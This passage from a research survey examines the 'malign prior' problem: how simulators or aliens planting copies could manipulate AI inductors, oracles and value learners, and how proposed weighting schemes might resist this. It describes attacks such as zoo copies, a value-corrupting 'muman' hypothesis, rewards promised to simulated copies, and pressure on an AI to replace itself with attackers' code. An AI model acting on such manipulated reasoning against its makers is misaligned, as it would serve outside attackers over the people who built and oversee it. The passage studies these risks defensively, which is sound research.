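For r above 1, this is largest when s = 1 − 1/√r. A single attacker with enough resources would then choose as follows.

| Score per unit given up (r) | Share of weight the attacker buys | Value given up | Expected value won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.999 |

A small error causes only a small loss. If r is 1.21, for example, the attacker gains about 9% of the weight. But a fourfold error gives the attacker half. Competition makes things worse for the humans. If many rivals each keep acquiring weight until more would bring no net gain, the natural copy's share falls to 1/r, which is 25% instead of 50% when r is 4.

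A correct metric can also have an r above 1 if the aliens care less about the space they give up than humans do. The people in the zoo then receive something they really value, and both sides may gain, as in other trades between parties with different tastes.

A tight budget limits the damage an error can do. Suppose the attackers can spend only a hundredth of the value of the natural copy's region. When r is 4, they get about 4% of the weight, so a rough metric would protect the humans well. When r is 100, they get half. As r grows without limit, as it does for free empty space, even the smallest budget is enough to get most of the weight.

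This suggests a more modest goal than a correct ranking, namely a metric that counts only what almost any civilization would want for itself, such as matter and usable energy. Aliens who handed over a million stars would lose something they could have used, even if the stars were useless to humans. The exchange would not be fair, but the loss may be enough to deter the attack. But the metric would have to count only lasting control, because otherwise the aliens could lend the same stars to one zoo after another and take them back each time.

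### Learning the ranking from data that attackers cannot touch

The aliens can copy x, but they cannot alter the sensor readings on the natural Earth, so x is genuine evidence there. Suppose x includes a century of records of where people settled and what they paid for land. A rule that the humans fixed in advance could turn these records into a ranking without predicting anything, and the aliens could not change the result. But the records cover only places people have been. To apply them to distant galaxies, the inductor has to predict what people would value there, and the aliens can plant copies that later receive data in which people suddenly pay fortunes for empty space.

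The humans could also write the ranking themselves. They did induction before they had the machine, and they already know that life needs matter and energy. The circularity is therefore less strict than it first appears, but the resulting metric would still be rough and have the weaknesses described above.

Another possibility is for a machine to learn what people value through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner observes a teacher and infers which goals would explain the teacher's behaviour. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that this has the same problem, because if aliens can corrupt the learner's predictions about the teacher, they can corrupt the values it infers. A reply agrees that the method only moves the problem to another level.

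The same commenter divides the problem into two tasks. The learner must give the true hypothesis a probability roughly comparable to those of the malicious ones, and it must act sensibly while both remain plausible. Watching the teacher exposes a malicious hypothesis only when it disagrees with the true one, so the attackers will presumably put off any disagreement until late. The commenter suggests that the learner use this delay by strongly discounting the times for which its predictions are uncertain and learning the teacher's instrumental goals for the earlier period. Instrumental goals are things people want as a means to other ends, such as working machines or a reserve of fuel.

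According to the reply, this is a decent approach if people are content with instrumental goals and use a bootstrapping procedure, in which each stage helps to build the next. The reply compares the idea to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner may decline to answer but must be accurate when it does.

Letting the inductor decline to answer would also make larger errors in the weighting tolerable. Suppose it answers only if at least 99% of the weight supports the answer. A natural copy with slightly more than 1% of the weight can then block the aliens' message, so the metric can overrate the planted copies until their combined score is about 99 times the natural copy's. Without any weighting, a thousand planted copies would pass the threshold, and the inductor would give the wrong answer. The free empty space in the earlier example would have the same effect. The threshold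 also lets the aliens silence the inductor easily, since they need only a little over 1% of the weight, but the humans would then only have to wait a year.

The period over which the learner can infer goals reliably may still be too short for an influence measure. Knowing that people want fuel and working machines next year helps with decisions about next year. But the natural copy's advantage over a zoo copy comes mostly from what its people may do much later with distant regions of space, and the learner would discount those times most.

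## Letting a utility function do the weighting

A commenter under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* thinks that a copy that would have far more impact on Earth should act as if it were there. According to the commenter, a consequentialist (an agent that judges actions by the value of their results) will do this anyway if it has the correct utility function, so it needs no separate influence measure and nobody has to build in the behavior by hand.

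### Copies that drop out of the sum

Let p_i be the agent's probability of being copy i, and let U_i(a) be the value of what happens if copy i takes action a. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ_i p_i·U_i(a).

Only differences between actions affect this choice. For two actions a and b,

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ_i p_i·[U_i(a) − U_i(b)].

If copy i ends up with the same outcome whatever it does, its bracket is zero and it drops out, however large p_i is.

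Suppose the natural copy has a probability of one in a billion, and its message decides whether people settle a million star systems worth 1 unit each. All the other copies are in simulations that end a second later, whatever they print. The natural copy's message then changes expected utility by 10^(−9) × 10^6 = 0.001 units. The other copies' messages don't change it at all, so this small difference settles the choice. The agent can remain almost certain that it is in a simulation and still act for the sake of the star systems.

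The sum treats the copies' choices as separate. An agent with linked copies would compare whole policies instead, but a copy whose outcome is the same under every policy doesn't affect that comparison either. More generally, according to another forum comment, ordinary hypotheses determine the choice despite their low probability, as long as utility has much lower variance under the simulation hypotheses.

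The full sum also contains information that one number per copy leaves out. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be either of two copies and can print A, B or C. The results are worth 10, 9 and 0 for the first copy, and 0, 5 and 5 for the second. B is best, with an expected value of 7 against 5 for A and 2.5 for C. The copies' stakes are 10 and 5, so weighting by stakes gives the first copy two thirds of the weight. An agent that did what was best for the more heavily weighted copy would print A instead of B.

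### An oracle and a border dispute

Matolcsi makes a similar argument in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, using a story about an oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humans are in a dispute with a neighbouring alien civilization. They ask the oracle how likely their President would be, ten years later, to approve of how they handled the crisis if they went to war, and how likely if they gave in to the aliens' demands.

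The ordinary evidence favours war. But the oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because simulations containing only an oracle and its observations take little computing power, and that the most likely reason to run them is to influence oracles elsewhere. It also concludes that the aliens' values are more common among possible simulators than human values are. Simulators with the aliens' values would show it an approving President if it advised giving in and a disapproving one if it advised war. It therefore predicts that giving in will lead to approval.

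Matolcsi thinks part of the trouble is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence about simulations. A farmer whose planet is taken over by aliens can object that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that he does not exist beyond the one sentence it has heard from him. But Matolcsi thinks the decision would still be easy to manipulate even if the oracle accepted that the humans were as real as itself, because simulating everyone on Earth takes few resources compared with what a civilization can gain by influencing the whole future of another universe.

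He argues that the bigger mistake was to ask only for a probability. The humans cared about the probability of a good result weighted by the importance of the decision, and the dispute matters far more in a world where it determines who controls large parts of the universe than in a simulation of one planet.

Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation of someone writing about simulations, and that it will end soon after he finishes, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. He would still refuse a $100 bet that the message will appear. Suppose he gave it a probability of 90% and a friend offered even odds. Counted in dollars, the bet has an expected gain of $80. But he would win only in a simulation that is about to end, where money is worthless, and he would lose in the worlds where he could have spent the money.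 If a dollar there is worth 1 unit, the bet has an expected value of

0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 100 = −10.

Simulators can therefore change an agent's probabilities just by running more copies. To change its expected values, they have to offer something the agent cares about, which Matolcsi regards as a deal rather than manipulation. He allows that a simulation in a huge universe might be very large, or that its inhabitants might receive rewards outside it, so decisions there could matter more than decisions in a small unsimulated universe. He still expects unsimulated worlds to matter much more overall, because the same decision is even more important for people living in the huge outer universe.

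A commenter objects that expected values still require a prior over worlds, which gives attackers another way to manipulate the agent. If the agent's prior makes the attackers' universe a hundred times as probable as it should be, they can offset the loss of one unit in the agent's world by promising slightly more than a hundredth of a unit in theirs. Further observations would not correct the prior as long as both worlds look the same from the inside.

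The participants also disagree about whether a prior can be wrong in this sense. Matolcsi finds it plausible that there is an objective measure of how real each world is. The commenter thinks that people choose a prior much as they choose their ethics, although mathematical facts make some choices far more natural than others. A third participant doubts that any coherent measure exists in the most general case, and the lack of one would undermine both probabilities and expected values.

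### Agents without the right utility function

The consequentialist reply does not help a pure predictor, which aims only for a good score and has no preferences about the world. The inductor in the sealed-room story is such a predictor. Under log loss, every copy's penalty depends on the forecast, even in a simulation that ends a moment later, so no copy drops out of the sum.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggests changing the oracle's goal to giving accurate answers to its makers in the unsimulated universe, so that it would be indifferent to its performance in simulations. But the designers would have to define formally which universe that is. In another thread, a participant who had proposed that an AI should disregard simulation hypotheses conceded that this was the difficulty. A definition that excluded only simulations would still include zoo planets.

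#### Values learned from a teacher

If nobody can write down the correct utility function, the agent has to learn it. Attackers who corrupt its predictions about a human teacher then also corrupt the values it learns. In an example from a comment elsewhere, an attacker called Mu convinces the AI that its teacher is really a "muman", a being that imitates a human to take over the learning process and whose real values are Mu's.

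This attack is more serious than adding simulated copies to the sum, because it changes the value of the natural copy's outcome as well. Suppose that humans value the million star systems at 1,000,000, while Mu would pay as much to keep them empty. If the AI gives the muman hypothesis a probability of 99.9%, it values settling the systems at

0.001 × 1,000,000 − 0.999 × 1,000,000 = −998,000.

It therefore leaves them empty, even if it knows for certain that it is the natural copy.

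One reply in that thread was that Mu can interfere only with the simulated AI. An AI in the unsimulated world that acts as if it were outside Mu's simulation would watch a real human and learn the right values. Defining "outside" is a problem, and an AI that is unsure of its values also cannot safely adopt this policy from the start, because its true values might turn out to concern the simulators.

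#### Rewards that belong to each copy

Simulated copies also stay in the sum if each copy values its own reward. A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* imagines aliens who credibly promise to run trillions of simulations of an agent and to reward every simulated copy that does what they want. If 99.9% of its copies are in such simulations, an agent that follows causal decision theory should comply. The aliens then influence the agent even though it isn't trying to influence them by its choice.

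For example, suppose that the natural copy receives 1,000 units of reward for refusing, while each of a trillion simulated copies receives 1 unit for complying. If the agent is equally likely to be any of them, the expected gain from complying is

(10^12 − 1,000) / (10^12 + 1) ≈ 1 unit.

The number of copies matters again, as it did under equal weighting. If the reward is just a number that the program receives, the aliens can also provide it using almost no resources beyond those needed to run the copies. An agent that valued only star systems would ignore that reward.

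The comment drew two objections. The first is that a trillion simulations do not necessarily have a trillion times the prior weight of one, as the discussion of the universal prior showed. The second is that an agent in the unsimulated world learns it was wrong as soon as the promised reward fails to arrive. Threats can stay credible for longer, because the simulators would have to carry them out only against copies that disobey. The commenter replied that the agent may already have handed over its power or built a copy of the aliens' own agent by the time it learns it was wrong.

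Matolcsi has no good answer for selfish agents. He doubts that it makes sense to care about "this me" and not about other copies. But he considers one kind of selfishness coherent, in which a person cares more about beings, including simulated copies, the more they resemble him. For someone like that, a trillion happy copies would be a real benefit, and the aliens' offer would be a deal.

### Keeping the true hypothesis in contention

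The commenter's plan for learned values, proposed under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, works only if the true hypothesis stays roughly as probable as the malicious ones. To that end, the commenter would let hypotheses mention the agent's source code with little complexity penalty, and would perhaps also supply models of physics or of how physical events translate into the agent's observations.

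The plan also relies on periods about which the hypotheses agree. The hypotheses cannot disagree all the time, because the malicious one loses weight whenever the agent sees the teacher do something that hypothesis failed to predict. If the malicious hypothesis gave a probability of 1% to what the teacher did and the true hypothesis gave 99%, that observation would reduce the odds in favour of the malicious hypothesis by a factor of 99. It would take four such observations to overcome a lead of 20 bits, and sixteen to overcome a lead of 100 bits.

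The commenter accepted the comparison with KWIK learning in a limited sense. A KWIK learner withholds answers it is unsure of, and this agent would similarly avoid risks where it is unsure of its utility function. This caution works only if the agent gives the true hypothesis enough weight to be unsure.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to remove the source of the malicious hypotheses' lead. To predict what an agent observes, a hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and bridge rules, which translate the state of the physical world into, say, the pixels of one particular camera. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules are probably longer than the laws.

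Their example of what goes wrong is a towel thrown over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. If the agent's hypotheses are about its own pixels, "the laws of physics change when every pixel is black" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, so the agent takes it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it, because stating it in terms of particles would require an enormously long description of that camera and towel.

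Attackers who write their data somewhere easy to describe need much shorter bridge rules. Kosoy's example on the podcast AXRP was a saving of 100 bits, which makes the attackers' hypothesis 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely as the true one. The attackers can then predict a wonderful outcome if the AI replaces itself with a program of their choice, and a terrible one if it doesn't.

#### Hypotheses about physics and programs

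A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory is a joint belief about the physical world and about the outputs of programs. For example, an agent may not know the result of a long calculation or what number the computer running it will display, but still believe that the two will match. The hypothesis does not include the agent's location.

An infra-Bayesian belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges a policy by the worst case in the set. The agent therefore doesn't need a definite probability for what a program will output. With ordinary probabilities, the next step would give the useless result that nearly every program is always running.

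#### Finding out which programs are running

A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines from a hypothesis which programs the universe runs. It compares what the physical world would be like if a program had one output with what it would be like if the program had another. If the two worlds are completely different, the universe is running the program, but if they are the same, there is no reason to think it is.

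Cases in between give a probability. Suppose a lamp is certain to be on if a program outputs 0, and has a 30% chance of being on if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 30%, so the probability that the program is running is at least 70%.

The agent finds itself by applying this test to its own source code instead of using bridge rules. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, it considers its program with a red room as input. It asks whether the world would look different if that program chose to raise the left hand instead of the right. If so, the universe runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room.

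This test does not count copies. A universe with eighty copies of the agent in red rooms passes it just as a universe with one does. Kosoy defends this by arguing that copies are hard to count. Two servers running the agent in different rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether a single computer counts as more than one copy if it calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or if it has thicker wires.

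For simulation warfare, this means the universe runs the inductor both on x followed by the person's real answer and on x followed by the aliens' message. Nothing here corresponds to the formula N/(N + n), and a thousand planted copies with the same input have no more effect than one copy.

#### Valuing computations and choosing a policy

The agent's utility also depends on which programs are running and what they output. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, wants the universe to run the calculations of a physical model that contains many paperclips. Kosoy accepts that a thing and a simulation of it are therefore equally valuable. Under this theory, a copy doesn't matter more just because it is non-simulated, but it can matter more if its choices determine more of the computations that the agent cares about.

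The agent chooses by updateless evaluation. For each policy, it assumes that its source code follows that policy, works out which programs would then be running, and compares the results. Kosoy and Appel add the restriction that the agent takes responsibility for its action after a history only if the universe has also run it on every earlier part of that history. Someone could run the agent with false memories, and if it had to take responsibility for such copies, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. The restriction doesn't exclude the planted inductors, since the aliens feed them x from the beginning.

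Selfish agents remain a problem. Kosoy and Appel define a selfish agent's loss as the negative of its best-off copy's utility, a definition they call somewhat arbitrary. Aliens would then need only one well-treated copy instead of trillions. A pure predictor scored this way would also do perfectly by printing either the person's answer or the aliens' message, because some copy receives each.

The monotonicity principle is a firmer commitment. Under it, running an additional program can never make the agent worse off, because the agent can never be certain that a program is not running. A more detailed description of the world might reveal it. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it gains nothing by trying to prevent a program it dislikes. It therefore cannot prefer that a program simulating a person in misery not run. Aliens could not threaten such an agent with simulated suffering,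 but only because the agent would not object to the suffering.

Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, including that humans are not perfect physicalists, that the theory is flawed, or that people should accept the odd conclusion. A year later, one of them reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* and still considered this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection. The theory was also incomplete when they published it, because they had worked out its basic mathematical properties but had not proved that such agents learn faster than ordinary ones.

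### How much of the attackers' lead remains

In a comment thread, Kosoy claimed that the theory reduces the problem of malicious hypotheses, because without bridge rules they still exist but no longer have an astronomical advantage over the true hypothesis. Christiano agreed that they lose one advantage but argued that they keep another, because they can still gain weight by singling out influential agents.

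Kosoy replied that a smaller lead makes confidence thresholds useful, because the true hypothesis can then block a harmful action without being the most probable. Christiano answered that this fails once the malicious hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability. The true hypothesis must therefore be within about 30 bits of them, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. With the 100-bit lead in Kosoy's example, the true hypothesis would have a probability of about 10^(−30), and no practical threshold would help. Christiano did not think removing bridge rules would bring it within 30 bits.

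Kosoy asked what was left for the malicious hypothesis to exploit. Once the bridge rules are gone, a hypothesis only has to explain the laws of physics, and it is not obvious what a hypothesis about simulators explains about those laws that the true hypothesis does not. The question is a good one, but it doesn't quantify the remaining gap.

Kosoy also suspected that different agents in one universe would come to agree under the theory, though she had neither a proof nor an exact statement of the conjecture. Aumann's agreement theorem, a standard result about shared beliefs, assumes that agents start from the same prior. On AXRP, she explained that ordinary AI agents don't meet this condition, because each defines its prior from its own point of view. An AI can then conclude that it is in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, does not. If the conjecture is true, this could not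 happen between agents that both follow the theory, but it would apply to an AI and its user only if the user also reasoned this way.

Christiano preferred an agent that chooses actions by their expected utility and uses induction only to learn how its choices affect what it values. Malicious hypotheses might then dominate its predictions about its own experiences, but not its judgments about the things it considers morally valuable. This is close to the consequentialist reply under Taylor's post, and Christiano recognized the same limit. If the agent defines its utility by induction on its experiences, for example by learning from a human, it becomes vulnerable again, with or without bridge rules. Kosoy answered that her theory already evaluates policies this way and is a formal version of updateless decision theory, with some added detail about the utility function's inputs.

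Christiano and Kosoy also disagreed about whether a well-designed inductor would consider the attackers. Christiano thought that an inductor which finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources badly, because it could have used them to become that smart itself. Kosoy replied that the inductor only has to reason about what attackers would do, without simulating them. Christiano agreed that this was better, but still thought it wasteful to learn about the world by reasoning about other agents' reasoning, instead of learning directly what those agents have learned.

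Kosoy then asked about a case in which the evidence for a simulation is sound. Suppose the best explanation for the exact value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, was that simulators like to simulate universes with that value, and that humans found this evidence convincing too. It would then seem rational for an AI to reason about the world by reasoning about the simulators. A rule that deleted every hypothesis containing simulators would make the AI ignore good evidence. A consequentialist with the right utility function could accept the evidence and still choose its actions by the difference they make, whereas a pure predictor would have to forecast whatever the simulators were likely to show it.

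## Weights based on realism, computing cost or description length

Other proposals base a copy's weight on something besides what its choice can change, such as how realistic its world is, how much computation a hypothesis requires, how many bits it takes to point to the copy, or how rarely anyone has much influence. Most of these proposals would also suit a pure predictor, which has no utility function.

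### Realism scores

One proposal from research on controlling AI multiplies the utility of each possible world w by a score r(w) for how realistic that world is. It grew out of an attempt to stop an agent from trading with parties it can never meet. In that attempt, a random event X switches the agent on, and its designers reward it only for value that exists because of X. Distant trading partners cannot observe X, so they would offer the same deal whether or not it happened, and the agent gets no credit for what they offer. But if the agent is in a simulation, the simulators can observe X, so an agent that thinks it may be simulated still has a reason to please them.

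The first remedy was to write realism into the goal. The agent would value human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, lasts for trillions of years and has the usual limits on how fast information travels. But if every other universe has the same fixed value, the agent ignores all miracles. It would dismiss a divine voice coming from every electron as an unlikely quantum fluke. A less drastic option is a graded score that is close to 1 for plausible universes and much lower for miraculous or clearly simulated ones. The agent can then still function in a strange universe once it has enough evidence of being in one.

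Suppose the agent cannot affect the score. Divide the possible worlds into kinds, k, each with a prior probability P(k) and a score r(k), and let E[U | k, a] be the expected utility of action a in a world of kind k. The agent maximizes

Σ_k P(k)·r(k)·E[U | k, a].

An agent with no realism scores, but with prior probabilities proportional to P(k)·r(k), would maximize the same sum divided by a constant. The two agents therefore make the same choices. For example, if an agent gives a probability of 99.9% to being in a simulation, and simulations score one in a million, it acts as if that probability were about 0.1%. A pure predictor has no utilities to multiply, but it could use the altered prior directly. The equivalence fails if the agent can change the score. For instance, if worlds without visible glitches score higher, the agent might work on hiding glitches.

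An agent that really is simulated does worse under this policy. Suppose that refusing a request gains 1 unit if the world is unsimulated, while complying gains 500 units if it is simulated. If the agent assigns a 99.9% probability to being simulated, complying has an expected value of about 500. At 0.1%, complying has an expected value of about 0.5, so the agent refuses and forgoes 500 units if it is simulated. The proposal treats this loss as unavoidable, since any rule that stops an agent from acting as if it were simulated makes it do worse when it is. A large enough offer, such as 5,000 units, would still outweigh the score and lead the agent to comply. The proposal therefore recommends a bounded utility function with an upper limit that is easy to approach, so that nobody can promise much more than the agent could get anyway.

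The designers also have to keep the total probability of realistic worlds far above that of simulated ones. Otherwise attackers could make up for the low score by building more simulations, as they can against influence weights. Giving all simulations together a fixed share of the probability would prevent this.

Zoo copies pass the test with r close to 1, because their planets consist of ordinary matter, obey the known laws of physics and can last as long as other planets. Even if every simulation scored zero, zoo copies could still outnumber the natural ones. To give zoo copies a lower score, the designers would have to formally define what it means for someone to have arranged a planet and make the score depend on it. The proposal is not meant to do this. Under it, even a simulation that met all the physical conditions would count as equivalent to a real world, and its inhabitants would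 matter morally.

### The speed prior

A penalty for long computations could lower the weight of zoo copies as well as simulated ones. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor starts from the intuition that an inductor shouldn't have to model aliens to predict a person in a room. The speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that run for longer, might favor hypotheses about just the room, because a program for the zoo hypothesis would also have to compute a large universe around the zoo planet.

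In a simple version of such a prior, doubling a program's running time halves its weight. Suppose, for illustration, that simulating the person and the room takes 10^20 steps and simulating a region of space with aliens and zoos takes 10^50. The slower program's weight then falls by a factor of 10^30, or about 100 bits, relative to the faster one's, which would cancel the attackers' lead in Kosoy's example.

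Taylor doubts that this would work, because a program can predict what happens in a zoo without simulating one. An insurance company similarly estimates how many houses will burn down without simulating any fires. The program could contain the laws of physics and a general method of reasoning about their consequences, similar to logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It might conclude that civilizations tend to build zoos, that most planets with a sealed room and this x are therefore zoos, and that the aliens' message will probably come next. Taylor thinks such abstract reasoning can be compact and efficient.

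A commenter objects that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to know which bits they would choose. The commenter therefore doesn't see how a hypothesis about an Earth that aliens control could get more weight than one about an Earth they never touch, unless there are so many possible kinds of aliens that their hypotheses together outweigh the untouched-Earth hypothesis. For example, if a thousand alien-control hypotheses each had a hundredth of the untouched-Earth hypothesis's weight, the person's real answer would get a probability of only 1/11, or about 9%.

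The strength of the objection depends on the message. A program can hardly find a message that reflects details of the aliens' psychology without modelling them closely. But if any capable reasoner could work out what would manipulate the humans, the program could find the message by the same reasoning, without simulating anyone.

A comment in another thread describes a further difficulty for attackers under a speed prior. They have to predict the data correctly until they strike, so they need a model of the humans' world, and the time it takes to run counts against them. A faster, rougher model would reduce that penalty, but they would lose weight for its errors. Their best option is to trade speed against accuracy exactly as the humans' prior does, so they first have to work out what that prior is. They would still keep any advantage from the anthropic update.

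All this concerns inductors like Solomonoff's, whose hypotheses are programs that print the data. Taylor finds it unclear how abstract reasoning would fit into a naturalized inductor, but would be surprised if adding a speed prior to one solved the problem. One reason for doubt is that a speed prior penalizes a whole hypothesis about the world, not each copy in it. Once the inductor assigns high probability to the universe containing alien civilizations, the computation needed to model them no longer favours one copy over another.

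A stronger penalty on computation may work better. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means using the same adjustable numbers in many places. For example, a convolutional network applies one small rule at every point of a grid, which makes it well suited to simulating the Game of Life. Without sharing, a network that updated a million cells for a thousand steps would need separate numbers for a billion updates, and training would have to set them all correctly. Simulating a hidden civilization would therefore require a very large number of separately trained numbers, but so would any long calculation that repeats the same step. Taylor suggests studying whether a similar argument could cover some networks that do share weights.

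### Pointers of different lengths

The universal prior can also assign weights to the copies within a single world. Wei Dai proposed this in the late 1990s, though he later rejected it. In the usual picture, as in his comparison of Predictoria and Adversaria, a program combines a description of the world with a pointer to one place in it. Copies in the same world differ only in their pointers, and a copy whose pointer is ℓ bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ).

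If the natural copy has a 20-bit pointer and a thousand simulated copies have 35-bit pointers, the natural copy has 2^15 = 32,768 times the weight of each simulated one, and 97% of the total. A copy's weight depends only on the length of its pointer, not on whether it is natural. If aliens put another copy, either a simulation or a zoo planet, beside the largest black hole in the region, and its pointer needs only 15 bits, that copy has 32 times the natural copy's weight and 97% of the new total.

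The approach has advantages over equal weighting. Equal positive weights for infinitely many copies can't add up to one, but weights that shrink as the pointers get longer can. The approach may also avoid having to count copies. Christiano considers a computer two atoms thick that splits into two computers, each one atom thick. Each layer of the thick computer already had its own pointer, so the total weight stays the same, and nobody has to decide when one copy became two.

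One critic objects that such weights reflect no real difference between the people. Suppose a million men called Joe wake up in identical rooms, and the shortest pointer to each is his room number in binary. If programs are written with three symbols (0, 1 and an end marker), each extra digit divides the weight by three. Room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four (1010), so under these weights each Joe should think he is 3^3 = 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

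The same weights can lead to bad bets. A woman wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. In binary, the second number is one digit longer, so she gives room 1 a probability of 75%. Each time, she can accept a bet that pays her $30 if she is in room 1 and costs her $70 if she is in room 2. She expects to gain

0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5,

so she accepts both times and loses $40 overall.

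Room numbers are only a stand-in for the shortest pointers, which nobody knows. The critic imagines ten rooms with prime numbers that rise from left to right, hats that get larger from right to left, and pigeons on every second hat singing less and less popular songs. Equal weighting gives each occupant a probability of one tenth. A description-length weight depends on whether it is shorter to refer to the primes, the hats or the pigeons, which depends on the programming language. The shortest programs might also mix the description of the world with the pointer, and then nobody could compare pointers separately. Christiano's example also assumes that the pointer picks out atoms. If that assumption is right, aliens could give their planted machines more weight by building them with thicker wires.

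Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, applies description length to the simulation argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations die out before they can simulate their ancestors, almost none of them choose to, or we are almost certainly simulated ourselves. The last possibility relies on counting minds. Leuenberger's formula corrects the count:

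odds of being simulated = (|S| / |R|) × (sdf(S) / sdf(R)).

Here |S| and |R| are the numbers of simulated and real mental states. The substrate-dependent factor, sdf, is the average weight of a mental state on a given kind of hardware, such as brains or electronic processors. It is higher if short programs can extract such states from the physical history of the universe.

Leuenberger gives no values for this factor and calls finding workable approximations a grand challenge. Suppose there are a thousand simulated states for each real one. The odds of being simulated are about even if extracting a simulated state takes 10 bits more than extracting a real one, and about a million to one in favour if it takes 10 bits fewer. Program lengths could easily differ by more than a few bits, so Leuenberger considers Bostrom's three options a false choice.

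The formula doesn't help against zoos. The copies there have the same kind of hardware as natural ones, so the factors should be about equal and only the number of copies would matter. Engineers could also manipulate the factor. Leuenberger suggests designing hardware with an extremely low factor, so that people could exploit the minds on it without having to consider them equals. Attackers could presumably design hardware with a high factor instead.

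### Algorithmic idealism

Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, also uses description length but gives no weights to individual copies. In his theory, a person is a self state, x, which is all the information that makes up the person at one moment, including memories. What the person experiences next depends only on x. A next state y is likely if it takes little additional information to compute y from x, however many brains or computers contain x. Müller means this as a law about what will happen, not just a method of guessing.

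Asking whether one is in a simulation then makes no literal sense, because a self state is not located in any one of the places that contain it. A person can only ask what will happen next, such as whether the Moon will suddenly vanish and a strange creature will appear in its place and claim to have created the world. Müller expects ordinary life to continue because induction from the self state x predicts this, even if simulated people far outnumber unsimulated ones.

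Running a closed simulation therefore makes almost no difference to what its inhabitants should expect, and neither does switching it off. Müller imagines a computer that simulates a simple world containing a woman called Charlie. If its owner switches it off, Charlie disappears from the screen, but the probabilities of her next experiences barely change, because her self state still fits that world best. If the owner instead puts a giant pink rabbit next to her house, the figure on the screen will be astonished, but the original Charlie will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit, because the owner did not alter her self state. Müller calls the astonished figure a changeling, after the folk tales in which a demon swaps a baby for another being.

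In the sealed-room story, the aliens intervene in a similar way when they feed x to the planted copies and then switch to their own message. If Müller's theory applies to inductors, a thousand planted copies count no more than one, and zoo copies are no different from simulated ones. But the humans are safe only if the person's answer is easier to compute from x than the aliens' message. Müller's preliminary mathematical model uses a version of the algorithmic probability in Solomonoff's inductor, so the argument that the universal prior is malign may apply to it too. In that case, the message really would be likely to come next.

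No outside observer could test the theory's claims about what a person experiences, because someone who had really woken up inside a computer would give the same report as a mere replica with the same memories.

### A penalty for having influence

Picking one item out of N takes about log2 N bits, and a pointer of that length has a weight of 1/N. One commenter notices that this resembles Hanson's leverage penalty, which makes the prior probability of having power over N people inversely proportional to N.

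In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky derives the penalty by counting. Suppose at most ten people can share sole responsibility for an event, and at most ten events can decide any one person's fate. Then at most 100 people are responsible for each person's fate. A population of M therefore contains at most 100·M pairs of a responsible person and an affected person. Someone responsible for X people accounts for X of these pairs, so at most a fraction 100/X of the population can be responsible for that many people.

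Now suppose that a natural copy can decide the fate of 10^15 people, and that each of a billion simulated copies affects one person. Influence weighting alone gives the natural copy 99.9999% of the weight. If the inductor also multiplies each copy's weight by a penalty of 1/N, the natural copy has

10^15 × 10^(−15) = 1,

and each simulated copy has 1 × 1 = 1. The natural copy is back to about one billionth of the total, as under equal weighting. The same cancellation would stop aliens from buying weight with worthless space, because a zoo copy that scores 1,000 for its empty region also incurs a penalty of 1/1,000. But they could still gain weight by building more copies.

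Evidence can overcome a low prior in ordinary cases. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, all depending on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being in such a position is about 10^(−68). Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain about a megabit per second. But such evidence doesn't raise the probability of being a natural copy relative to a simulated one, because all the copies have received the same x.

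The number of people affected cancels out, so the importance of a claim to such power depends only on how strong the evidence for it is. Suppose a mugger claims to be able to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10^100) and tears open the sky to prove it. Believing the claim would take roughly 10^100 bits of evidence, which no human could receive. The victim might therefore pay because the evidence is strong, while remaining certain that the claim is false, a state of mind Yudkowsky finds odd. A physicist would likewise have to reject a well-supported theory if it implied that our descendants could create that many people. Yudkowsky still sees no better prior than one that penalizes both leverage and complexity.

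For copies, the leverage penalty may also count the rarity of influential positions twice. Such positions get a low prior because they are rare, but an inductor that lists one natural copy and a billion simulated ones has already taken that into account. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this with a lottery, here with smaller numbers. On a planet of a trillion people, one person wins, and a million meet pranksters posing as lottery officials. A woman who is told that she has won should therefore be suspicious, and bystanders should be exactly as suspicious, although they have nothing to gain. The number of pranksters fully explains the suspicion, without any penalty for the woman's special position. An inductor that already knows how many copies of each kind there are can likewise omit the leverage penalty.
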